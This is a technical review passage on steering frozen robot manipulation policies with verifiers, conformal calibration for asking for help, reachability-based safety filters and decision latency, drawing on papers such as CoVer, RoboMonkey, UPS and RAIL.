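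Steering can improve a policy's performance on tasks with several steps without making it complete them more often. In PolaRiS, CoVer raised π0.5's success rate from 10.7% to 33.3% for scrubbing a pan with a sponge, from 0.7% to 5.3% for putting all the food in a bowl, and from 0.0% to 0.7% for stacking blocks on a tray. The block-stacking gain is one success in 150 attempts. Scrubbing the pan accounts for 34 of the 42 additional successes, so the average gain of nine percentage points comes mostly from that task.

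Yet the robot got further in all three tasks. Average progress, which gives credit for partly completed attempts, rose from 33.1% to 44.3% for the blocks and from 38.3% to 47.0% for the food. Both tasks require the robot to move two objects. If it moved each one correctly 8% of the time, independently, it would complete 0.6% of attempts. If it moved each one correctly 23% of the time, almost three times as often, it would still complete only 5.3%. A useful verifier can therefore look almost worthless on a long task if success rate is the only measure.

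Gains have often been larger in unfamiliar settings. CoVer gained 31 points on unfamiliar tasks in SIMPLER and 15.5 on familiar ones. RoboMonkey gained 25 points on unfamiliar real tasks and about nine on familiar simulated ones, though the change from a simulator to a real arm may matter as much as the change of tasks. V-GPS raised success from 33% to 63% on a table an inch lower than usual, and from 18% to 35% on a tabletop absent from its training data. Kwok and colleagues conclude that their verifier is less sensitive to unfamiliar conditions than the policy it steers. That seems plausible for new objects and backgrounds, but the poor results with π0 show that it does not extend to a new policy.

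### Do gains shrink as policies improve?

Gains from steering must eventually shrink as policies improve, because a policy that almost always succeeds has few mistakes left to correct. The evidence is mixed on whether this is already happening. The CoVer paper makes the most direct comparison, using the same verifier to steer π0 before and after additional training. On unfamiliar tasks, the training raised the unsteered policy's success rate from 29.7% to 48.7%, and the gain from steering fell from 31 points to 13. The steered success rates were almost equal, at 61% before the training and 62% after, so training and steering seem to have corrected many of the same mistakes. On familiar tasks, the training helped much less, and the gain from steering rose from 15.5 points to 21.5.

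Kwok and colleagues measured error as the distance to the demonstrator's action and also found smaller benefits for more accurate policies. RoboMonkey reduced this error by 15.3% for Octo, the least accurate of three policies, by 8% for CogACT, and by 5.3% for SpatialVLA, the most accurate. The verifier was trained on OpenVLA's actions, so some of the difference could reflect how closely each policy resembles OpenVLA.

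DiVeR's results, by contrast, indicate that a good policy can still benefit from steering. In RoboCasa, DiVeR raised the success rate about twice as much with π0.5 as with the weaker π0. Each verifier was trained on runs of the policy it steered, so it didn't have to transfer to a different policy. On LIBERO-Long, DiVeR's gain of 5.8 points removed 35% of π0's failures, while RoboMonkey's gain of 6.7 points removed 13% of OpenVLA's. The two systems differ in too many ways for a fair comparison.

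Researchers also tend to test better policies on harder tasks. π0.5 is newer than OpenVLA, but it succeeded in only 3.8% of attempts on PolaRiS, while OpenVLA succeeded in 35% on RoboMonkey's real-world tasks. Comparing gains across papers is therefore a poor way to tell whether steering is becoming less useful as robot policies improve. To find out, researchers would need to test successive policies on the same tasks, each with a verifier trained for that policy.

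### Evidence from outside the laboratory

The papers on V-GPS, FOREWARN, RoboMonkey and CoVer report no commercial deployment, though companies may have deployed such methods without publishing that. The papers' real-robot tests used one arm at a time on short tasks with household objects or toy food, in most cases with no more than 20 attempts per task. They don't show whether the gains would last through weeks of work in a warehouse or a home, where lighting, objects and instructions keep changing.

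## What happens when no candidate is acceptable, and what can be guaranteed?

Plain best-of-K selection always executes one of its candidates, even when all of them are bad. Such cases can be quite common because plans from one policy tend to fail together. Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy gave a robot arm a clear instruction in each of 20 scenes about which of two bins to put a cup in. In five scenes, none of the ten sampled plans was predicted to put the cup in the right bin.

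The robot could refuse any plan that scores below a threshold, but the scores alone don't show where to set it. A VLM may give plans an 80% probability of being right and be right much less often than that. Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy's system, UPS (uncertainty-aware policy steering), sets the threshold using examples whose right answers are known. It also gives the robot two alternatives to executing a plan.

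### Execute, ask or get help

UPS presents the narrated outcomes of its ten plans to a VLM as a multiple-choice question. The last option is always "none of the above". The VLM gives each option a probability, and the prediction set contains every option whose probability reaches a threshold.

The paper illustrates this with a block that must go into one of several holes. The table shows the VLM's probabilities for three instructions and the robot's response to each if the threshold is 0.35.

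| Instruction | Misses the hole | Back left hole | Back right hole | None of the above | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Put it in the back left hole | 0.05 | 0.83 | 0.07 | 0.05 | Execute |
| Put it in the hole on my dominant-hand side | 0.04 | 0.42 | 0.39 | 0.15 | Ask |
| Put it in the front left hole | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.07 | 0.87 | Get help |

If the set contains a single plan, the robot executes it. If the set contains several options, the VLM writes a question for the user, adds the answer to the instruction and checks the options again. If the set contains only "none of the above", a person takes over and moves the arm with a hand controller.

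UPS learns from these corrections, so it can add a missing skill, which selection alone can't do. It records the difference between the person's actions and those the base policy would have taken, and trains a small network, called a residual policy, to predict that difference. A second network determines when to apply the correction. The base policy stays frozen. Afterwards, only five of the ten plans can include corrections, so a bad correction can't remove what the policy could already do.

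The three rules leave some cases unclear. When the set contains one plan and "none of the above", the system asks the user a question, but the user may know which hole they want without knowing whether the robot can hit it. The set can also be empty, if the VLM spreads its probabilities so thinly that no option reaches the threshold. No rule covers an empty set, though stopping seems sensible.

To reduce the VLM's overconfidence, UPS has it list what the user might mean, estimate how likely each meaning is, and then judge the options under each meaning separately:

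P(option) = Σ_θ P(option | θ) · P(θ | instruction)

where θ runs over the possible meanings. Suppose all ten plans use the right-hand hole, and the VLM gives a 60% chance that the user is right-handed. If it is 95% sure of the correct option under either meaning, the right-hand hole gets 0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.59, and "none of the above" gets 0.41. Both pass the threshold of 0.35, so the robot asks.

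### How calibration sets the threshold

UPS finds its threshold with conformal prediction, a method that turns a model's scores into sets containing the right answer with a chosen probability. It needs a collection of calibration examples. In UPS, each example is a sequence covering a whole task, such as grasping a cup and then placing it. A person marks every correct option at each stage, and the robot executes a correct one to reach the next stage. The sequence then gets a nonconformity score:

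κ = 1 − (lowest probability the VLM gave to any correct option at any stage)

Suppose the VLM gave 0.90 to the only correct option for the grasp. At the second stage, either bin was acceptable, and the VLM gave them 0.45 and 0.40. The score is 1 − 0.40 = 0.60. A high score means that the VLM gave a low value to at least one correct option.

With N sequences and an error budget ε, UPS sorts the scores from smallest to largest and takes the one at position

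⌈(N + 1)(1 − ε)⌉

where the brackets mean rounding up. If that score is q, the prediction set contains every option with a probability of at least 1 − q. With 99 sequences and a 10% error budget, the position is 100 × 0.9 = 90, so q is the 90th smallest score. If q is 0.65, the threshold is 0.35. Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy used 80 sequences and a 15% budget, which gives the 69th smallest score.

The rule works because, if a new sequence comes from the same source as the 99 old ones, its score is equally likely to take any rank among the 100. It therefore has a 90% chance of being no higher than the 90th smallest old score, in which case every correct option at every stage passes the threshold. The 90% chance holds even if the VLM's probabilities are badly wrong, but poor probabilities lower the threshold, which makes the sets larger and the questions more frequent.

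The argument requires exchangeability, meaning that shuffling the old and new examples would make no statistical difference. Single decisions within a task don't meet this condition, because the scene at the second stage depends on what the robot did at the first. Whole sequences can meet it if each starts afresh. Calibrating on whole sequences also makes the guarantee cover the whole task. If three stages each had a separate 90% guarantee, all three sets would be right only 73% of the time if errors were independent, and possibly as little as 70% otherwise. The disadvantage is that each sequence's score comes from its worst stage, so the threshold is lower than a single stage would need.

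### What UPS achieved

Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy tested UPS on two tasks with a real arm, putting a cup in one of two bins and a block in one of two holes. In a third task, in simulation, the arm placed a square nut on a peg with its handle pointing left or right. Each test used 20 clear and 20 ambiguous instructions. The researchers report that the prediction sets met the 85% target on all three tasks. Ideally, a set would contain one option for a clear instruction and two for an ambiguous one. Their method of listing possible meanings came closest to combining good coverage with few unnecessary questions. Asking the VLM to reason step by step before giving probabilities often led it to treat nearly all instructions as ambiguous, so the robot asked almost every time.

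The table shows how often the robot completed the task, as reported in the published version of the paper. FOREWARN here is the same kind of steering without calibration.

| Task | Instruction | Base policy | FOREWARN | UPS with questions | UPS after corrections |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nut on peg (simulated) | Clear | 45% | 65% | 60% | 70% |
| Nut on peg (simulated) | Ambiguous | 25% | 25% | 55% | 65% |
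| Cup in bin | Clear | 35% | 80% | 85% | 90% |
| Cup in bin | Ambiguous | 35% | 50% | 65% | 80% |
| Block in hole | Clear | 30% | 65% | 70% | 75% |
| Block in hole | Ambiguous | 30% | 40% | 55% | 70% |

The paper reports an improvement of 30 percentage points over FOREWARN in ambiguous cases. In simulation, the questions alone produced the full gain. On the real arm, the questions added 15 points, and the other 15 came after the residual policy learned from human corrections. The simulated figure is uncertain because an appendix gives FOREWARN's success rate as 0% instead of 25%.

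Across the three tasks in the table, UPS's questions raised the pooled success rate with ambiguous instructions from FOREWARN's 38% to 58%. The 95% confidence interval for the gain is roughly 2 to 38 points. With clear instructions, FOREWARN succeeded 70% of the time and UPS 72%, so calibration made practically no difference there. Part of the gain in ambiguous cases must come from having the user's answer, which FOREWARN never gets. The experiment didn't include a robot that always asked, which would have shown how large that part is.

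UPS also made fewer mistakes. With ambiguous instructions on the cup task, FOREWARN executed a wrong plan in eight of 20 trials and UPS in two. In five other trials, UPS correctly called for physical help, which counts as a failure in the success rate. After training on the corrections, UPS completed 16 trials instead of 13, but it executed a wrong plan in the remaining four. The extra training helped the robot complete more trials but did not reduce how often it executed a wrong plan, though 20 trials are too few to be sure.

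The researchers compared the amount of human help with the amount used by two older methods. In HG-DAgger, a person watches the robot and takes over whenever they see fit. EnsembleDAgger calls for help when several copies of the policy disagree about what to do. The figures are the share of each run under human control.

| Task | UPS | HG-DAgger | EnsembleDAgger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nut on peg | 5.8% | 20% | 27% |
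| Cup in bin | 6% | 10% | 16% |
| Block in hole | 5% | 6% | 26% |

This measure counts a question as a single time step, although a person takes several seconds to read and answer one, but it also ignores the time an HG-DAgger supervisor spends watching. UPS also succeeded more often than either of the other methods after learning from the same number of corrections. However, only UPS had a verifier choosing among plans, so the success rates don't show that its corrections were better training data.

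### What the guarantee covers

UPS takes its calibration method from KnowNo, a system for robots that plan in words. In *Robots That Ask For Help*, Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023) had a language model propose four possible next steps, such as putting the plastic bowl or the metal bowl in the microwave, and added a fifth choice, "an option not listed here". They then used conformal prediction to decide which choices to keep. If more than one remained, the robot asked for help.

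KnowNo assumes the robot can carry out whichever step it chooses. In an office kitchen test with a mobile robot and a target of 85%, the robot chose an acceptable plan 87% of the time but completed the task only 76% of the time. Execution failures accounted for the 11-point difference. UPS narrows this gap because its options are predicted outcomes of movements the policy has proposed. If the policy can't reach a hole, none of those outcomes will include the block going in.

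The guarantee for UPS still assumes that the predictions and narrations are right. If the world model predicts the cup will land in the clean bin when it would fall on the floor, UPS can choose the correct option on its list and still drop the cup.

KnowNo also needs more human help to meet its guarantee when the model is weak. With GPT-3.5, which was biased toward the last two options regardless of their content, it still reached the 85% target for planning, but the robot asked for help in 86% of cases, compared with 67% for a stronger model. In a multi-step task where an arm sorted toy food, the robot asked at least once in 92% of trials, even with a target of only 75%. KnowNo's sets contained 1.72 options on average, versus 2.04 for a simpler method that added up the model's raw probabilities.

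The 85% is an average over situations like those in the calibration set. If half the instructions are ambiguous, the robot could respond correctly to all of the clear ones and only 70% of the ambiguous ones and still meet the target. A user who gives mostly ambiguous instructions would then see a lower rate. The 85% may also not hold when the rooms, objects or ways of speaking differ from those in the calibration set. For the cup task, the test instructions came from the same list as the calibration instructions, so the test doesn't show how well the threshold works with new wording.

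The coverage guarantee is also an average over the calibration sets that the researchers might have collected. With 80 sequences and a 15% error budget, the true coverage for any one set will usually lie between 76% and 92%. Ren and colleagues collected 400 examples and used a stricter threshold, which made them 99% confident of reaching their target. Getting the same confidence with 80 sequences would require setting the threshold at the 76th smallest score instead of the 69th, and the robot would ask more questions.

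The target is for how often the robot responds correctly, and asking for help can be a correct response. On the cup task, UPS either completed the task or correctly asked for help in 90% of trials, for clear and ambiguous instructions alike. In simulation, the rate was 80%, slightly below the target but well within the margin of error for 40 trials.

The guarantee also doesn't establish how often the robot is right when it acts without asking. If the robot acts on its own in 40% of cases and asks or gets help in the rest, the permitted errors, which are 15% of all cases, could all fall within that 40%. Then 37.5% of its independent actions would be wrong.

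The guarantee does not cover physical harm. Conformal prediction counts a cup in the wrong bin and a cup of hot water in someone's lap as one error each. Lowering ε reduces both, but it can't ensure that the remaining errors are harmless.

### Plans with a verified way out

Control engineers handle physical hazards with safety filters, which check each command before the robot executes it and replace it if necessary. Many of these filters use reachability analysis, which calculates all the states a system could reach from its current one. The robot may then execute a plan only while a safe fallback remains available.

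Wan and colleagues describe a filter of this kind for an arm working next to a person. It permits an action only if the arm could still stop before the person could come within its range. Suppose the action takes 0.1 seconds, braking takes another 0.2 seconds, and people move no faster than 2 metres per second. The person can cover 0.6 metres before the arm stops, so the filter permits the action only if they are more than that far outside the arm's range. Otherwise the arm brakes. One planner in the survey applies the same principle to self-driving cars. The car follows its intended path only while a second path branching off it leads to a state where the car can remain safe indefinitely.

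This reasoning needs a model of how the arm brakes, a limit on how fast people move, and an accurate measurement of where the person is. It also needs a precise definition of the hazard, in this case a moving arm within a person's reach. If all of these are right, the conclusion holds for everything the person might do, not just on average.

When a VLM judges plans against the instruction "serve the water", the instruction doesn't define the hazard. The hazard might be a spill, a gripper in the water or a cup left at the edge of the table. FOREWARN's predictions also have no error bound. The right fallback is unclear too, because braking hard protects a person nearby but may spill the water.

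Generative policies can still work with such a filter if the hazard is simple. Jung, Anthony and colleagues (2024), in *RAIL*, put one on diffusion policies and other imitation-learned policies. The system works as follows:

1. While the robot executes one part of its plan, RAIL predicts the state it will be in at the end of that part.
2. The policy proposes the next movement from there.
3. RAIL calculates a volume that is certain to contain every part of the arm throughout the movement, including the moments between the policy's time steps, and checks whether it touches an obstacle.
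4. If it doesn't, RAIL looks for a stopping movement that could safely follow.
5. If it finds one, the robot executes the proposed movement and keeps the new stopping movement in reserve. If either check fails, the robot follows the stopping movement it already had.

The robot therefore never starts a movement without a verified way to end it. This provides recursive feasibility, which ordinary steering lacks. *From Demonstrations to Safe Deployment* (2025) distinguishes fallbacks that stop the robot along its intended path from those that lead it somewhere else. Stopping on the path seems to suit a learned policy better, because the robot then resumes from a position the policy was already going to pass through.

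In Jung and colleagues' experiments, RAIL reduced the collision rate to 0%, compared with 5% to 35% for the unfiltered policies. Some of the best policies did worse with the filter because part of their success had come from breaking the safety rule. A few weaker ones did better because the filter pushed them into a different, safe way of doing the task. RAIL requires the true positions of the robot and the obstacles, which is a strong assumption for a robot in a cluttered kitchen.

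### Filters that learn the hazard

Latent safety filters are a compromise between these two approaches. They do the reachability analysis inside a learned world model and learn the hazard from labelled images, so nobody has to write equations for hazards such as spilling. Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025) used one to stop a robot arm from spilling sweets out of an open bag (*Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*).

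A classifier ℓ(z) first learns to give a latent state z a positive number if the scene is safe and a negative one if the sweets have spilled. But a filter that waits for a visible spill reacts too late. If the arm has jerked up the bottom of the bag, the sweets will fall out whatever it does next. The filter therefore learns a safety value V that looks ahead:

V(z) = min{ℓ(z), max_a E[V(z′)]}

where z′ is the state that the world model predicts after action a. If the bag is still full but every possible action leads to a spill with a value of −1, then V is min{1, −1} = −1. The state counts as unsafe although nothing has gone wrong yet. When V shows that the robot is on the verge of such a state, a second policy takes over and chooses the action with the highest predicted safety value.

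In Nakamura and colleagues' experiments, the filter reduced safety failures by 63.6% compared with an imitation-learned policy on its own. On the real arm, the same filter corrected a person operating it by remote control and hardly interfered with a policy that was already careful. *AnySafe* (2025) lets the user change the hazard by supplying an image of what to avoid, and its filter treats states that are sufficiently similar in the latent space as failures.

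These filters give much weaker assurance than RAIL's geometric checks. Nakamura and colleagues state that even a perfectly trained filter would be safe only with respect to the data behind its world model and classifier. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (2025) describes a world model whose training data contained no recordings of a robot entering a dangerous area. The model's prediction for that area showed the robot jumping to a safe place, and a filter that relies on such a prediction will let the robot drive in.

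Conformal prediction can also set the threshold of a safety filter, to limit the chance that an unsafe action is accepted. Mootz, Amani and Akhavian (2026), in *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models*, tested three such filters in a simulated maze, where a planner pushed a ball towards a goal. A randomly placed block was visible only to the camera. All three filters were set to accept at most 2% of unsafe actions, and all came close to that target.

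The first filter used the latent states of the planner's own world model. It accepted 1.8% of unsafe actions overall, but 15.3% of those that were unsafe because of the block. The world model had learned to predict the ball's motion, but its latent states contained almost no information about the block. In 600 pairs of scenes that differed only in the block's position, the filter never distinguished the safe scene from the dangerous one. It still met its target because most unsafe actions involved the maze walls, which it handled well. An average error rate can hide a dangerous weakness in a steering verifier in the same way.

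A filter with its own encoder, trained only to recognise danger, accepted 2.9% of the unsafe actions caused by the block. It also refused fewer safe actions, 16.1% compared with 30.2%. The third design, which added safety labels to the world model's training, helped little.

### Combining a filter with a selector

A filter can rule out dangerous plans, but judging which of the others serves the user best requires a selector, which offers no fallback. The obvious way to combine them is to sample K plans, discard those that fail the safety check, and let the VLM choose among the rest or pick "none of the above". If no plan passes, the robot follows its last verified stopping movement. The filter should keep checking while the robot moves, because a person may step into its path after the VLM has chosen.

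The order of selection and filtering matters because if the VLM chooses first and the filter then rejects its choice, the robot brakes even though the VLM's second choice might have been safe. In Mootz and colleagues' maze experiment, which also put selection first, the planner compared 300 samples, chose one plan, and submitted its actions to the filter one at a time.

| Filter | Reached the goal | Stopped short of it | Hit a wall | Hit the block |
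|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72% | 0% | 37% | 11% |
| Planner's own latent states | 39% | 61% | 1% | 3% |
| Separate safety encoder | 72% | 22% | 6% | 1% |

The first two columns cover only the episodes with a reachable goal, and the last two cover all episodes. The filter with its own encoder prevented most collisions without reducing the number of goals reached, but the other filter made the planner reach far fewer goals. Checking several plans before choosing one might recover some of those lost goals, provided the plans differ enough that the filter doesn't reject them all for the same reason.

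Checking more plans also weakens a statistical guarantee. If a filter has a 2% chance of accepting each unsafe plan and its errors are independent, it will accept at least one of ten unsafe plans 18% of the time. The VLM may then pick that plan, since it looks harmless. To keep the overall risk at 2%, each calibration example would have to be a whole set of candidates, scored by the unsafe plan that came closest to being accepted. Mootz and colleagues calibrated their filters on random actions and left extending the guarantee to actions chosen by a planner for future work.

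The filter and the selector should preferably not depend on the same world model. If a shared model wrongly predicts that a cup will stay upright, the filter will pass the plan and the VLM will receive a narration of a successful delivery. A separate encoder reduces this risk. A geometric check like RAIL's avoids it for collisions, but detecting spills still depends on a learned prediction.

Refusing every plan is safe only if the robot can wait safely. UPS asks its questions between stages of a task, when the arm can safely hold a block still. An arm that stops to ask while tilting a full cup may spill the water before the user answers.

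## Is steering fast enough for a moving robot?

Steering is fast enough when little changes while the robot decides, such as when it picks up a cup that nobody else touches. If someone moves the cup during that time, the chosen plan may no longer fit the scene. This problem doesn't appear in most simulated tests because the simulation pauses until the computer has chosen a plan.

### The time budget

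A controller that runs at 15 Hz sends the arm a new command every 67 milliseconds, so a chunk of eight actions lasts about half a second. If the arm waits for each decision, it stands still for the full decision time T. The computer can also prepare the next decision while the arm carries out the current chunk, which lasts T_H. Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *SAVE-WAM*, give the remaining wait as

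max(0, T − T_H)

FOREWARN's 64-step plans last about 4.3 seconds at 15 Hz. Wu and colleagues measured 3.7 seconds per decision, of which the world model's predictions took 0.1 seconds, the narrations 1.3 and the choice 2.3. An arm that waited for every decision would stand still 46% of the time. If the system chose the next plan while the arm carried out the current one, it would finish about 0.6 seconds early and the arm wouldn't have to wait. But the choice would be based on camera images at least 3.7 seconds old, and an object moving at 10 centimetres per second travels 37 centimetres in that time.

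The pause may matter less in practice. An appendix lists plans of 120 to 140 steps for the cup and the bag. If the arm carried these out in full, each decision would cover eight or nine seconds of movement.

### Sampling or verification can be the bottleneck

The VLM accounts for 97% of FOREWARN's decision time. A version without a world model took 22.0 seconds, partly because its VLM processed many patches of each image, whereas FOREWARN's VLM receives one compact item per predicted state.

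In CoVer, by contrast, sampling is the slow step. Kwok, Zhang and colleagues needed 453 milliseconds to sample and score 16 candidates from π0.5 on an RTX 5090 graphics card. Sampling took 445 milliseconds. The verifier added only 8, less than 2% of the total, because it processes the image and instruction while the policy is still running.

Each extra candidate adds about 26 milliseconds, and 32 candidates take 873 milliseconds. CoVer's reported success rates come from runs with 40 candidates, more than the timing table covers. If the trend continues, 40 would take about 1.1 seconds.

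RoboMonkey takes about 650 milliseconds to choose each action from 16 candidates on an H100, a data-centre graphics card. Kwok and colleagues saved 41% of the time by drawing most candidates from a fitted Gaussian instead of the policy, so the seven-billion-parameter verifier accounts for almost all the time that extra candidates add. RoboMonkey also evaluates one action at a time, so a movement of 60 actions requires 39 seconds of computation. A system that evaluates chunks of eight actions needs only eight decisions for the same movement.

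Good engineering can affect speed as much as the choice of method. *PACT-VLA* (Zhu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) generated and scored four candidates from π0.5 in 60 milliseconds on an RTX 5090. CoVer takes 146 milliseconds for four candidates from the same policy on the same type of card. PACT-VLA shares computation between candidates, which probably explains part of the difference.

### A verifier with fewer than a million parameters

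The verifier that Hsieh and colleagues trained on a policy's own successes and failures is called HDH, for Hindsight Decision Model with History. It has about 845,000 parameters, roughly 8,000 times fewer than RoboMonkey's verifier. HDH stays small partly because it reuses the policy's own image encoder. It receives:

- a coarse 8-by-8 grid of image features from each of two cameras
- the position of the arm and gripper
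- the eight actions the robot would execute from the candidate
- a summary of what the robot saw and did at up to three earlier decisions

The network relates the actions to one another and then to the images, and outputs a probability of failure. The robot executes the candidate that is less likely to fail. HDH does not take the instruction as input, so each task needs its own verifier.

Hsieh and colleagues trained on 80 of the 100 runs for each simulated task and used the other 20 to monitor training. The training procedure picks a run at random and then a moment from it, because failed runs tend to last longer and would otherwise dominate the training data. For the real robot, the researchers used 150 runs and counted any run in which a person had to intervene as a failure.

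With two candidates on an H100, HDH took a median of 718 milliseconds per decision, compared with 681 for the unsteered policy. The paper reports this as a 5.4% increase, but both figures include the time the simulator takes to carry out the actions, so the added 37 milliseconds are more informative. About 11 of those come from generating the second candidate and 26 from scoring. Zhu and colleagues measured about 43 milliseconds for π0.5 to generate a single chunk on an H100, so HDH might nearly double the policy's own computing time. Even so, 37 milliseconds is only about half a control step at 15 Hz.

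Using a large general-purpose model as the verifier took far longer, with a median of 7.4 seconds for GPT-6 and 27.7 seconds for GPT-5, including network delays. A chunk of eight actions lasts 0.53 seconds, so a real arm would spend most of its time waiting for either model.

In simulation, HDH raised the average success rate from 78.8% to 82.3%. With 600 attempts per method, the margin of error on this gain is about 4.5 percentage points, so the simulated result alone is weak evidence. The real-robot results, with 50 attempts per task and method, are stronger:

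| Task | Without HDH | With HDH |
|---|---|---|
| Put a soft toy on a plate | 64% | 94% |
| Take a cube out of a drawer and close it | 38% | 52% |
| Put a strawberry in a closet and close the door | 32% | 56% |
| Average | 44.7% | 67.3% |

The gain on the drawer task could be due to chance (p = 0.23), but the gain over all three tasks very likely isn't. When the toy was far away, the unsteered policy sometimes closed the gripper too early, while the steered policy kept approaching.

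The real robot's policy ran on a remote server, and the robot requested each new chunk two control steps, or 133 milliseconds, before the old one ran out. If the decision and the network delay together took longer than that, the arm would have to wait. Hsieh and colleagues report smooth operation but did not measure how long each part of the process took on the real robot. They also never tried more than two candidates, so it is unclear how much a larger set would help or how much time it would add.

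### Ways to save time

**Verifying once per chunk** lets the robot move for longer between decisions. An arm that waits 453 milliseconds for each decision would be still for 46% of the time if it executed eight actions per decision at 15 Hz, but for only 18% if it executed 32. However, with 32 actions it would move for more than two seconds before the next decision.

**Computing before the task starts** keeps slow models out of the control loop. CoVer's VLM takes about 11 seconds to write its eight phrasings, but it does so only once. Once the VLM in *Visual Verification Enables Inference-time Steering and Autonomous Policy Improvement* has drawn the gripper's path, comparing five candidates with that path takes less than a millisecond. The user still has to wait at the start, and anything prepared in advance can become wrong when the scene changes. For example, if CoVer's VLM has written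 "the blue can", that phrasing becomes ambiguous when someone puts a second blue can on the table.

**Choosing while the robot moves**, which researchers call asynchronous inference, avoids pauses, but the robot acts on old observations. *Understanding Asynchronous Inference Methods for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) puts the delay of large VLAs at tens to hundreds of milliseconds, even without a verifier. Such delays can lower success rates in fast tasks. On 12 simulated tasks that include throwing, catching and balancing, Zhu and colleagues found that a simple asynchronous policy's success rate fell from 75.1% with a delay of one control step to 48.9% with a delay of four.

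One remedy is to predict where the robot will be when the new chunk starts. *VLASH* (2025) does this by adding the movements the robot has already committed to, but that calculation can't reveal that someone has moved the cup. PACT-VLA instead generates candidates from the old observation and chooses among them with a newer one, taken one control step before the switch. It reuses the policy as the verifier and gives each candidate A the score

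E = ‖v(x_τ, τ, o_new) − (ε − A)‖², where x_τ = (1 − τ)A + τε

Here ε is random noise, and τ sets how much of it the system mixes into the candidate A, from none at 0 to pure noise at 1. Given the new observation o_new, the policy predicts the direction v from the candidate towards the noise. A small error between v and the true direction, ε − A, means the candidate is close to what the policy would now propose. The system adds up the errors for several values of τ and executes the candidate with the lowest total.

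On three real tasks with 50 attempts each, PACT-VLA raised the average success rate from 60% to 82% by selecting plans with a score computed from a newer observation. Computing the same score from the old observation raised it to only 64.7%, so most of the gain came from the fresher information. With a one-step delay, the two observations were the same, and selection slightly lowered success on the LIBERO simulator. The score measures only agreement with the policy, so it can't correct a mistake that the policy makes consistently.

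Selection added no delay in these tests because a robot running at 30 Hz can switch chunks only every 33 milliseconds. One candidate took 35 milliseconds and four took 60, and both round up to two control steps. At 50 Hz, one candidate would take two steps and four would take four.

Xie and colleagues use nearly the same score to accept or reject a single plan. While the robot executes one segment of the plan, their system checks the next segment against a recent image. If the check fails, the system discards the rest of the plan and makes a new one. They tested this on a real robot that had to put a cube on a plate, and on a second task in which someone moved the cube during the attempt. The table gives the success rate and completion time.

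| Method | Cube on plate | Moved cube |
|---|---|---|
| Wait for each chunk of 16 actions | 90%, 44.1 s | 70%, 50.6 s |
| Plan while moving, 16 actions | 80%, 38.7 s | 30%, 46.2 s |
| Plan while moving, 32 actions | 40%, 23.9 s | 10%, 32.8 s |
| Plan while moving, with checks | 90%, 28.5 s | 70%, 33.4 s |

The checks brought the success rate back up to that of the robot that waited, and tasks took about two-thirds as long. Some of the time saved came from running the arm at a higher control rate.

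A faster check may be less accurate, but the loss can be small. On a simulated mug-hanging task, Xie and colleagues first checked each segment by generating a whole new plan for comparison. The robot succeeded 40% of the time and took 184 seconds. With the quick score, it succeeded 38% of the time and took 162 seconds. Running the check during the previous segment cut the time to 139 seconds without lowering the success rate further.

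**Distilling the verifier** means training a smaller model to reproduce a larger one's answers. Wu and colleagues suggest this for FOREWARN, along with storing the model's numbers at lower precision and reusing earlier computations, but have not tested any of these. A smaller model might lose the general knowledge that lets FOREWARN avoid an oily handle. HDH is not a distilled model, but it is an extreme case of the same tradeoff between speed and generality. It is very fast, but a new instruction can't change its scores.

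**Stopping at the first acceptable plan** saves time when the verifier's output is only yes or no. SEAL's candidates finish at different times, so GPT-4o can check the early ones without waiting for the rest. Wu, Li and colleagues report 347 milliseconds with ten candidates, compared with about 520 for RoboMonkey. The robot may miss a better plan that finishes later, and the search ends even if the verifier accepts a bad plan by mistake. On a physical robot, a world model's predictions would add to the decision time.

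**Verifying only at critical moments** would reserve a slow verifier for the choices that matter most. Wu and colleagues also proposed this idea but did not test it. *DiVeR* gives such moments more weight in training, but a system that verifies only at those moments has to recognise them while the robot is running. *CheckVLA* (2026) describes a fast monitor that decides when a mobile robot should replan. The monitor normally finishes within one 100-millisecond control step, while the policy takes 286 milliseconds. Replanning at the moments the monitor chose scored 3.9 points higher than replanning equally often on a fixed schedule.

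If a robot used FOREWARN's 3.7-second check for one decision in twenty, the check would add an average of only 0.19 seconds per decision. But the robot would still have to wait 3.7 seconds each time it ran the check, and it may not have that long at a critical moment, such as when a cup has started to tip.

### Tasks that remain out of reach

Kwok, Zhang and colleagues consider about 1.3 decisions per second adequate for most "quasi-static" manipulation, in which objects stay put unless the robot moves them. The moved-cube experiment suggests that a robot can also cope with occasional changes if it checks its plan often enough. Catching and balancing are harder. PACT-VLA succeeded in 77.2% of attempts on the fast simulated tasks with a four-step delay, but this doesn't show that a large VLA could do the same on a real robot.

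Contact can be too fast for any of these systems. A gripper moving at 10 centimetres per second covers a millimetre in 10 milliseconds, and a millimetre can determine whether a peg enters its hole or jams. A person walking at 2 metres per second covers 1.3 metres during one RoboMonkey decision, and 12 centimetres even in the 60 milliseconds PACT-VLA needs.

A robot that does such work therefore needs faster controllers underneath the steering system. The verifier can choose which hole to aim for or where to put the cup, while a force controller adjusts the grip and a safety filter brakes for people. If the cup begins to slip between two of the verifier's decisions, the force controller has to correct the grip on its own.

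## How does selection compare with other ways of changing a frozen policy's behaviour?

Without steering, the cup policy made a sound handle grasp about 30% of the time. Selection raises that share, and other methods can too. Guidance pushes a plan towards the handle while the policy is still generating it. Noise-space steering learns which starting noise leads to a handle grasp and gives the policy that noise. Retraining, the usual alternative to steering, changes the weights, so the policy is no longer frozen.

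| Method | Access it needs | Reaching behaviour the policy rarely samples | Extra cost per decision | Effect of errors in the reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selection | Samples | Only if it appears among the K candidates | K samples and K scores | The robot executes a bad plan, but one the policy proposed |
| Guidance | Every denoising step, and the reward's gradient | Possible with strong guidance | One or more gradients per denoising step | The plan can leave the range of movements the policy knows |
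| Noise-space steering | Control of the starting noise | Can make rare behaviour common | One small network | The robot learns to repeat the error |
| Retraining | Weights | Can add new skills | None | The error becomes part of the policy |

Selection works with any verifier that can rank plans, including a person or a VLM answering a multiple-choice question. Guidance needs a reward that changes smoothly with the plan, which FOREWARN's verifier could not provide.

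### Guiding the plan while it forms

The gradient of a reward gives the direction in which a small change to the plan raises the reward fastest. For a flow policy, guidance replaces the velocity v with

v(x_t, t, c) + λ · ∇R(x_t)

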